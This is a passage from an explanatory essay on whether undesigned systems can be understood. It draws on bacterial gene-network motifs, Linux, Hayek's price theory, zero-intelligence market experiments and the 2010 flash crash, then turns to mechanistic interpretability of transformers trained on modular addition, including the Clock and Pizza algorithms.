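Alon and Wentworth think that motifs are common because they are useful. But networks can also acquire motifs through the way they grow, and Solé and Valverde (2006) argue in *Are network motifs the spandrels of cellular complexity?* that many motifs may have arisen this way. A spandrel is the space between an arch and its frame. It is a by-product of building arches, even if someone later decorates it.

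Genomes grow partly by duplication, in which a cell accidentally copies a gene. Suppose a gene X controls itself and also controls Z. A copy of X, called Y, starts with the same connections, so X and Y control each other and both control Z. If a mutation then stops Y from controlling X, the remaining connections include a feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y and both control Z. Two ordinary accidents can therefore produce the loop without selection having to favour it.

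The unrelated transcription factors in different species are evidence that evolution did not simply copy whole loops. They are weaker evidence against this route, in which a loop forms within one species from a single duplicated gene. Lim and colleagues also note that a motif may be common because of a historical accident that later evolution never undid. They see this as a reason to study which networks could do a job, as well as counting the networks that exist.

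Calcott, Levy and colleagues (*Engineering and Biology*, 2015) think people often confuse a claim about a product with a claim about the process that made it. Biologists can confirm by experiment that a feed-forward loop now delays its output, even if the loop is a by-product that evolution didn't keep because of that delay. They could be wrong about the loop's history and still predict the effect of deleting a gene.

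The by-product theory weakens the argument that other undesigned systems will also have readable parts, though it leaves the known loops just as legible. If reliable control requires certain designs, we should expect similar designs wherever something selects for reliability. But if motifs come from gene duplication, we have less reason to expect them in a neural network, where training doesn't copy units. The evidence for integral feedback is stronger here because it depends on which designs can do the job, not on how often a pattern occurs.

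### *E. coli* and the Linux kernel

Designed software isn't necessarily more orderly than a cell. In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, Yan and colleagues (2010) compared *E. coli*'s control network with the kernel, or central part, of the Linux operating system. For Linux they used the call graph, which has an arrow from each function to every function it runs. In a library's program, for example, an arrow might go from "late_fee" to a function that rounds amounts to the nearest penny.

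Both networks are hierarchies, but with different shapes. *E. coli* has a few transcription factors at the top that control many genes at the bottom. In Linux, a large number of functions at the top depend on a small set of general-purpose functions at the bottom. Programmers write a general function once and reuse it wherever they can, so the groups of functions that carry out different tasks in Linux overlap a great deal. The corresponding groups of genes in *E. coli* are fairly separate.

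The two networks also change differently. In *E. coli*, the most connected parts have changed slowly, since a random mutation in one of them would disturb many others. In Linux, programmers have often revised the most heavily used functions, which they can do because they know which functions depend on the one they are changing and can update those at the same time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the bacterium's network is organised more for robustness, and the Linux network more for saving effort through reuse.

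Reuse makes Linux easier to understand, because a reader who understands one general function has understood something that appears in hundreds of places. But a mistake in that function can cause faults in all of them, as with the library's late_fee. In *E. coli*, a change to one of the many genes at the bottom is less likely to have such wide effects, so in this narrow respect the cell is easier to change one piece at a time, even though nobody designed it.

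The comparison has limits because the arrows represent different things. A transcription factor changes how much protein a cell makes from a gene, whereas a function that calls another waits for an exact result. Linux functions also have names, written interfaces and a history of changes, none of which appear in the call graph. Real software is also often less orderly than people assume. Calcott and colleagues cite the computer scientists Foote and Yoder, who called the usual structure of large programs a "Big Ball of Mud".

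### From cells to neural networks

Biologists have found parts of cells that they can name, predict and change, although nobody designed them. This is a counterexample to the reasoning of the engineer who would not look at the evolved circuit. The lack of a designer is therefore a poor reason by itself to give up on understanding neural networks, but they may lack some of the conditions that make cells understandable.

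Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, warns that the wiring of a successful circuit may reveal little about how it works. His examples include a reservoir network, in which the connections are random and never change. Frank built one with 20 nodes and fed it a signal of three overlapping waves. The network's loops kept the signal circulating, so the nodes' values depended on recent input. He then fitted a simple formula that used those values to predict the signal two time units ahead. The formula predicted well on parts of the signal not used for fitting, and it needed only 7 of the 20 nodes.

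A search for motifs in this network would find only those that chance produces, even though the network works. People can still explain how it works, because the nodes store a fading record of the past and the formula uses that record. But the explanation applies to the network as a whole, and no individual connection has a purpose that anyone could discover.

Frank suspects that many biological circuits began this way, and that selection often isn't strong enough to tidy them up afterwards. He expects bacteria to have the tidiest networks, because they live in large populations, where selection works better against small faults, and because a small cell has little room for unnecessary proteins. He thinks plants and animals probably have networks with more connections and more randomness. If he is right, *E. coli* was a good place to look for readable parts. But Lim and colleagues point out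 that human cells also have more feed-forward loops than chance would predict, so the difference may be one of degree.

Unlike a bacterium, a neural network doesn't need a design like integral feedback to protect it from unreliable parts, because its weights stay fixed while it runs and its units do exactly the same arithmetic each time. It does have to give good answers for many different inputs, which is also a kind of robustness, but nobody has shown that this requirement leaves so few workable designs.

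Motifs are also harder to define in a neural network. *E. coli*'s map has 519 of about 180,000 possible arrows, so most arrows are missing and patterns stand out. In a typical neural network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Before researchers can count patterns, they have to decide which weights are large enough to matter, and the answer may depend on the input. A transcription factor usually switches genes either on or off, whereas a unit in a network can easily have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. With superposition, a unit may also help store several unrelated features.

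Researchers who study neural networks do have the advantages that 1a3orn listed, such as being able to read every weight and rerun the network with one part changed. Biologists have less information. Lim and colleagues complain that much of the data on proteins does not even show which of two proteins acts on the other.

Frank's second example suggests how to use these advantages. He trained a circuit with only 12 adjustable numbers to predict whether a smoothed, randomly wandering signal would go up or down next. He could work out the best strategy in advance, which was to assume that the signal would continue in its latest direction and to be more confident if the latest change was large. The circuit started at chance and learned to do almost as well as that strategy. It kept two values as a memory of recent inputs and reduced them to one number before making its prediction. Frank could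 interpret that number because he already knew what a good solution had to keep track of. Biologists studying blood glucose had the same kind of help, because engineers had already studied integral feedback. For most of what a language model does, nobody has yet worked out what a good solution would look like.

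## What does the comparison with markets show?

A market is another system that nobody designed. Through it, buyers and sellers can settle a question that none of them could answer alone, such as who should use less tin this year. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this set a lasting limit on how fully anyone could explain an economy, and the policy writer Dean Ball has applied similar reasoning to neural networks.

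### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. A planner would need to know which machines are idle, which ships are sailing half empty, and who has an unused skill. Many people each know a little of this. Much of it soon goes out of date, and statistics leave it out because they lump together things that differ in place or quality.

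Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source has been lost or because someone has found a new use for it. A firm that makes food cans doesn't need to know which. If tin goes up from 20 to 25 pounds a kilo, and glass jars would do the same job for the equivalent of 22, the firm switches to jars. If enough firms do this, glass becomes more expensive too, and people who never bought any tin start to use less glass. Tens of thousands of people use less of what has become scarce, although perhaps only a handful know what caused the shortage.

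Each buyer or seller in a market could explain their own decision, which no unit in a neural network can do. But the price is harder to interpret. Hayek pointed out that a price doesn't follow from any property of the thing for sale. A chemist who knew everything about tin could not work out its price, because that depends on what else people want and what they could use instead. Similarly, a single weight in a network has no meaning apart from the other weights.

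Hayek thought people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it. Econlib (2016) describes prices with a phrase associated with him, "of human action, but not of human design".

In a later essay, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek argued that for systems like markets we can explain the principle and predict patterns, but not particular outcomes. An economist can predict that a shortage of tin will raise its price and that users will look for substitutes, and can rule out that users will respond to the higher price by wasting more tin. But the economist can't predict the price on a particular day or which firm will switch to glass.

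Hayek's main reason for the limit was a lack of data. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he said that economists, unlike physical scientists, can get numbers for only some of what they need to explain. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this the "data problem". He also finds a separate "theory problem" in Hayek's work, which concerns the models rather than the data economists put into them.

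### Are neural networks an order of this kind?

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball expects that no neural network will meet a demand for complete explanation. He was responding to a US Senate policy document, which suggested that opaque AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. Ball argues that developers grow networks rather than design them, and that systems which arise by gradually keeping whatever works are almost always inscrutable. A network also has to compress far more information than its weights could store separately, and he sees no clean way to do that. He accepts that researchers have identified millions of features, but expects that some of the rest will never have a rational explanation.

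Ball thinks engineers will make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. He objects only to regulations that require perfection, which large programs would also fail to meet.

His more general claim is harder to defend. He counts evolution among the processes that produce emergent orders, yet biologists can name, predict and alter the feed-forward loops in *E. coli*. Networks also fit his definition of an emergent order only loosely, because it excludes anything with a central organiser. Engineers choose a network's data and error formula, and the training program calculates every adjustment from a full set of weights. Hayek's planner failed because nobody could gather the relevant knowledge in one place, but the training program already has all of it.

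The same difference weakens the argument that networks must stay opaque. Ball himself says that researchers can measure everything inside a network "with perfect precision". They can also repeat a run with one part changed, whereas an economist who wants to know whether a mine closure raised the price of glass can't rerun the year with the mine open. If Hayek's limit came only from missing data and unrepeatable experiments, it wouldn't apply to networks.

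Ball thinks the difficulty of understanding networks runs deep because they remain puzzling even though researchers can measure them perfectly. But then the difficulty must come from something other than a lack of measurements. Ball attributes it to computational irreducibility, which Wolfram expects in trained networks but has not proved. Scheall's theory problem is a simpler possible explanation. Researchers may have all the numbers and still lack the concepts to make sense of them, as biologists did before anyone had described the feed-forward loop. Researchers could eventually develop those concepts, whereas irreducibility would be permanent.

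### A market of random traders

Economists can avoid both of Hayek's difficulties by building a small market in which they set every cost and record every offer. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Their traders did not reason, so reasoning could not explain the market's behavior.

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how the experiment came about. In 1989 Sunder was teaching a course on computer trading. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded in a market. One seller, for example, could supply a first unit at a cost of 34 dollars, a second at 46, and so on. Nobody knew anyone else's costs or values. The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Economic theory predicted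 a price of 82 to 86 dollars, where supply equals demand, and the traders' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

The students then wrote programs to trade for them and challenged their teacher to enter one. Gode and Sunder wrote a program with a single line. A seller asked for a random amount between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer offered a random amount between zero and what the unit was worth to it. The program had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise profit.

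Gode and Sunder measured success by allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible gains from trade that the market achieved. If a buyer values a unit at 100 dollars and it costs the seller 34, their trade creates a gain of 66, whatever price they agree on. The random traders achieved about 99 per cent, almost the same as the people. Gode and Sunder assumed that their software was faulty and searched it for months. They found many bugs, but fixing them made no difference to the result.

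They then used simple mathematics to show, in small cases, how the rules of the auction make trading efficient. If one seller with a cost of 0 and one buyer with a value of 1 each name a random number between 0 and 1, the bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time, so a single round has an expected efficiency of 50 per cent. If they can keep trying, the chance that they trade within five rounds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent.

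Competition from other buyers could spoil this, because the unit might go to someone who values it less. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 takes the highest bid, and a large crowd of other buyers value the unit at v, which is less than 1. With so many random bids, the highest from the crowd will be very close to v. The keenest buyer loses the unit by bidding below v, which happens with probability v, and the market then loses a gain of 1 − v:

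expected loss = v · (1 − v)

If the crowd values the unit at 0.9, the wrong buyer usually gets it but little is lost, while at 0.1 a mistake loses more but is rare. The expected loss is 0.09 in both cases. It is largest, at 0.25, when the crowd values the unit at 0.5, so expected efficiency can't fall below 75 per cent. Sunder reports the same lower limit, and says it rises to 81 per cent when sellers name prices as well. If the seller instead picked a buyer at random, the unit would almost always go to the crowd, and efficiency could be close to zero. The rule that the highest bid wins makes larger losses less likely, even though no trader weighs the chance of a mistake against the loss it would cause.

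### What the rules leave unexplained

Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that one of the supposed rules is really a fact about the traders. The simulation never let a buyer bid more than the unit was worth to that buyer. A real market can stop people from spending money they don't have, but it has no way to check their bids against what a unit is worth to them. Someone with 500 dollars who wants a unit worth 100 to them has to decide not to offer 200. When Gode and Sunder removed the simulation's limit on bids, the random traders no longer reached efficient outcomes.

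This objection is right, and Sunder allows for it in his later account by assuming that traders have the judgement to avoid losses. This requires very little intelligence, so the surprising part of the result still holds.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converged. In their comparison, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders that used past offers to estimate a new offer's chance of success. The rules and a little caution can therefore account for high efficiency, but steady prices seem to require some learning.

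The market's rules were a further complication. Gode and Sunder had mentioned, as a simplification, that each completed trade cancelled all other offers. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) tested the effect of this rule using 200 random traders, each with one unit to buy or sell. Average efficiency was 0.910 when trades cancelled the other offers. It was 0.497 when offers stayed in place, because each trader then had only one chance to name a price. In 500 runs of each version, the worst result with cancellation was better than the best without it.

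This supports the idea that rules matter more than reasoning, but it also shows how easily people can miss which rule matters. Gode and Sunder wrote the traders' program themselves and could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. They still treated one rule as a convenience, although it nearly doubled efficiency in the later test.

The experiment suggests that some properties of a whole neural network may have short explanations that don't mention what each part is doing. For example, the training data and the error formula might explain a pattern in a language model's output. Such an explanation would have limits similar to those of the random traders' rules, which predict the total gains from trade but not who will trade with whom.

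### The crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Few events in a real economy have left such detailed records. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), US regulators collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities at each exchange in every millisecond of the day.

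The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. As quoted by Mother Jones (2010), it traces the crash to an order at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about the crisis in Greece. A computer program carried out the sale, aiming for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which they exchanged 40,000.

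This rule is risky when volume rises without new buyers, as it did in the official account. The trade publication FOW gives the figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Firms with very fast trading computers passed the same contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy had fallen from 6 billion dollars at the start of the day to 58 million. Trading then stopped automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

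CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed the importance of the sale. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The seller was protecting a large portfolio against losses in the usual way, and the market had been getting worse well before the order. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit", although he said the sale sent the markets into shock.

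Another FOW article, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, reports that less than two weeks after the crash, regulators had already singled out a firm in their preliminary findings that had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. They could see what this firm had done, but they needed months to propose how its selling had spread through the market.

CME disagreed with the official account about what would have happened without the sale, not about the sale's size. Trading records can't settle this, because nobody could rerun the afternoon without the order. A sale that a calm market would absorb could do great damage when most buyers have left, so the small percentages don't refute the official account. Academic studies of the crash also typically used records of completed trades, which leave out orders that traders placed and then cancelled. Neither trade records nor order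 records include a trader's reasons.

Much of the dispute about the crash arose because nobody could run the relevant experiment. Researchers can run such experiments on neural networks, so the crash is weaker evidence about networks than it may seem. The 6502 chip is a closer parallel, because Jonas and Kording were not short of data and their methods still did not reveal how the chip worked.

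## How far have trained networks been read as programs?

Programmers who can't get a program's source code sometimes have to work out what it does from its binary, the file of numbers that a processor runs. They have no names or comments to help them, just as Jonas and Kording had none when they studied their chip, but skilled people often succeed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argues that researchers should read neural networks the same way.

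### Weights as a binary

Olah compares a network's weights to a program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and its features to the program's variables.

Comparing a network to a program suggests how a person could understand a system with too many possible inputs to list. A program with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations, but its code may fit on a page, and a person can understand the code without listing them. A network's weights are also a finite description. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, so Olah expects reading a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. But he points out that people have eventually understood very large binaries, such as operating systems.

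Variables matter most in Olah's account, and he would rather read a program written as one giant function than one whose memory had no coherent variables. A reader learns little from the line "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reading a binary has to divide the memory into variables before working out what each one means. This is fairly easy in most programs, because processors handle memory in bytes and a byte usually represents one thing. Similarly, because ReLU acts on each unit of a network separately, training often gives a feature its own unit, but often one unit responds to several unrelated things.

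The comparison between a trained network and a binary is weaker when it comes to how each is made. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and, in the words of the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone reading a binary therefore knows that a sensible division into variables once existed, which nobody knows about a trained network. The exceptions are artificial, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles from a written program.

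Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network can be read as a program. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) say in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most current research reverse-engineers only fragments of a network. Researchers have come closest to a complete translation in small networks that do one kind of arithmetic.

### A network that adds on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and 512 ReLU units to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

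They concluded that the network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. Two school formulas then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Here w is the angle for one hour:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb) = 0 + 0.87 = 0.87

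sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is where 1 is on the clock. The network still has to turn this position into an answer, so it gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

For c = 1, the score is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For c = 2, it is 0.87. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the output weights can store them. This last step therefore needs only multiplication by weights and addition.

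A lead of 1 over 0.87 is small, and it shrinks as the numbers on the circle get closer together. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30. Adding the scores for frequencies 1 and 5 gives:

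| Hours between the candidate and the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13, because the waves all peak there and are mostly out of step elsewhere. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

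### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation about circles in several ways. They first looked for waves and found that the numbers the network stores for each input had sizeable components at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. The final scores were also close to what the formula predicts. A sum of five cosines, one for each of these five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores for all pairs and all candidate answers.

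The remaining 5 per cent might have been a part of the network's method that the researchers had missed. To check, they replaced the network's scores with the sum of five cosines. This cut the already tiny error on new pairs by about 80 per cent, so the unexplained part was slightly harmful noise.

The researchers also found that for 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula using a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation. When they replaced all 433 activations with the formulas' values, the error rose by only 3 per cent and the network's answers were just as accurate.

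Finally, they used ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions in the units' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network do worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. This is much stronger evidence than Jonas and Kording got from ablating transistors, because Nanda and colleagues already had a specific hypothesis and could use it to predict what each removal would do.

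The same analysis showed progress during training that test scores did not. The network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly started to get the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well versions of the network saved during training did with only the five frequencies, and how badly they did without them. The circles had been forming since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came when a penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers.

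Someone who watched only the test results would not have seen the method developing over thousands of training passes. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

### Why those frequencies?

If a program contained the constants 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, a reader might ask the programmer why. No programmer chose a network's constants, but they can be explained in another way. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks without attention that add modulo 23. By the end of training, a single frequency dominated in each of the 512 units, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies.

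For a simplified version of training, He and colleagues proved that one frequency comes to dominate each unit. The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out largest, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows much faster than the others. A unit's frequency is therefore an accident of its starting weights, so there is no purpose behind it for a reader to discover.

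He and colleagues also explain how units that each give a noisy signal about the sum can together produce a reliable answer. Within each frequency, the units' waves are shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the output adds the signals. The explanation therefore has to describe groups of units, although each unit can also be described simply.

These results rely on a good deal of mathematics about waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training may not find a method even if that method can solve the task, and that earlier work has not fully explained why training on sums leads to waves.

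### Slices of a pizza

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of network trained to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, seemed to use Nanda and colleagues' method, which the paper calls the Clock. The second had its attention fixed so that it always gave both numbers equal weight.

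The Clock algorithm is hard to implement with fixed attention because it has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which a network that only averages its inputs can't easily do. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with fixed attention took the midpoint between the points for a and b on the circle and worked out the sum from its direction.

Three pairs on the 12-hour clock have the answer 1: 0 and 1, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8. Their midpoints are:

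| Pair | Angles on the clock | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |

All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, because 15 and 195 degrees point in opposite directions. Each answer has its own line, and the area around each line forms two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza. Doubling the angle gives the same direction for both slices, because twice 15 is 30 and twice 195 is 390, which is the same as 30, the position of 1.

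ReLU units can approximately double an angle. Two of them compute an absolute value, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At both t = 15° and t = 195°, this approximation gives 0.71, compared with the exact value of 0.87. The networks get closer by using more complicated combinations of units.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. When the midpoint is near the centre, its direction gives little or no information about the sum. If a network uses this method and has only one circle, it should fail on pairs that are almost opposite each other.

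Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from a network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for pairs certain distances apart, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the other circles can make up for the errors from one. The standard transformer was 100 per cent accurate with three circles.

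With a circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A formula can therefore explain three quarters of the variation and still describe the wrong algorithm.

The circles were less common than the first results suggested, and Zhong and colleagues explained only a minority of the networks they trained, even for a task this small. The numbers formed circles in 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The standard for what counted as a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But in some networks the numbers formed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these for later study.

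### Inside the last black box

Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of ReLU units. Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles angles. Neither group had explained how hundreds of units do this together. This is like knowing that a function sorts a list without knowing which sorting method it uses.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the layer in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Each unit has a preferred direction and is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction. Its output weights follow a wave shifted by twice the angle of that direction. Within one frequency, the preferred directions were spaced almost evenly around the circle, about 3 degrees apart.

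With this arrangement, adding up the units is a way of measuring an area. People can estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles and adding them up, and each unit contributes one rectangle. If there were infinitely many units, the total would be exactly

∫ relu(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ is a unit's preferred angle (with its sign reversed) and runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. With a few dozen or a hundred units, the rectangles leave small errors.

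Nobody would write an addition program this way, but the description is short, and Yip and colleagues found that it applied to another 150 transformers. It also explained why some networks that seemed to use the Pizza had scores closer to the Clock's than expected. These networks used extra waves at twice each main frequency, which made up for the Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite pairs.

### One algorithm or several?

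These findings raised a worry about larger networks. If small changes to a network lead to a different method for the same sum, researchers may have to work out each new model from scratch. Two papers from a group based mainly at McGill University in Montreal argue that the methods are not so different.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all the known methods to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem about one modulus into problems about its factors. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4, which gives 1 in both cases. The numbers from 0 to 11 that equal 1 modulo 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that equal 1 modulo 4 are 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1, the only number in both lists.

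A prime number such as 113 can't be split this way. But each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of high-scoring candidates, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets and argue that all the networks find the answer by combining them.

Their account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random for adding modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than δm if

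m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a 90 per cent chance and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For n = 1,000,000, it is about 12.6, so 13 are enough. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks trained with many moduli and found that the number grew this slowly. The network of Nanda and colleagues, which has five frequencies, is in the expected range.

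Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analyzed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. They took the relu units that shared a frequency and measured the total input to each one. In both networks, these totals formed a flat disc, which is what midpoints produce. The totals would have formed a circle if the network had already added the angles, as the Clock requires.

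They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. Networks with standard attention and those with fixed attention gave nearly the same results. In both, the strongest pairs were mostly two equal numbers or two numbers close together. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This seriously challenges the original explanation because it concerns the step in which attention was supposed to multiply. It doesn't affect most of the explanation, including the circles, the frequencies and the final scores. It also doesn't show that the networks Zhong and colleagues studied were the same in every respect. When they cut two example networks down to three circles, one made errors on particular pairs and the other made none, a difference that a description general enough to cover both networks would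 not predict.

Programmers also choose a level of detail when they describe a program. If two programs both search a road network by visiting the nearest places first, a manager could fairly say that they use the same algorithm, but an engineer fixing one of them needs to know how it stores the list of places. For the adding networks, the general account is better for predicting what an untrained network will learn, and the detailed accounts are better for predicting how damage will affect a trained one.

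### Several explanations of one network

The dispute so far is about whether different networks use different methods. Méloux and colleagues raised a harder problem when they found many working circuits, each with many interpretations, inside a single exclusive-or network. If that is usual, a convincing circuit may be only one of many, and its fit to the network's behaviour is weak evidence that the network works that way.

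Research on modular addition partly supports this objection. The Clock fitted the data well and passed several ablation tests, but still seems to have been wrong about one step. Explanations of networks trained on related tasks have also been challenged. Some researchers proposed that networks use a general version of the Clock to combine the members of any mathematical group, such as the ways to reorder a list. Others then found a different mechanism in networks trained to combine reorderings under the same conditions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the internal structure unexplained.

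But the same research shows how to narrow down the possible explanations. An explanation of a network that computes exclusive-or has to match only four cases, while one for addition modulo 113 has to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 input pairs, about 1.4 million numbers in all. It also has to match the units' activations and the effects of removing parts. Five cosines are a very short description of that many scores, and few other descriptions of that length would fit nearly as well.

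Yip and colleagues use this idea to measure how good an explanation is by how much computation someone would need to prove that the network behaves as described. Someone who doesn't understand a layer can still prove the claim by running the layer on every input, but this takes the most computation. Someone who understands the layer can take shortcuts. Where the explanation has gaps, the shortcuts fail, and the proof needs more computation or establishes less.

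*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* applied such proofs to many networks, and the proofs succeeded for a large share. Many of the networks where no useful proof was possible turned out not to fit the explanation. So these proofs can expose a wrong explanation, even when it sounds as convincing as a right one. But they don't show that an explanation is the only one possible, since two short explanations could both lead to proofs. Someone who only wants to predict or edit the network could then use either.

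### From adders to language models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does a single task. They could also draw on centuries of mathematics about waves and rotations, so once they saw regular waves in the weights, they knew which formulas to try. Nobody has comparable formulas for writing an apology or summarising a court case.

Researchers who study language models therefore usually explain one behaviour at a time. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published research on whether its model Claude handles dozens of languages separately or through a common core. The company's researchers used attribution graphs, which diagram the intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the model's response. According to Willison (2025), they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

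This is like finding that three branches of a software library call one function instead of each having its own copy. The difference matters to anyone editing the model, because changing a shared part should affect all three languages, while changing a separate copy would affect only one. Similar circuits are a good sign of sharing, but making such an edit would test it more directly.

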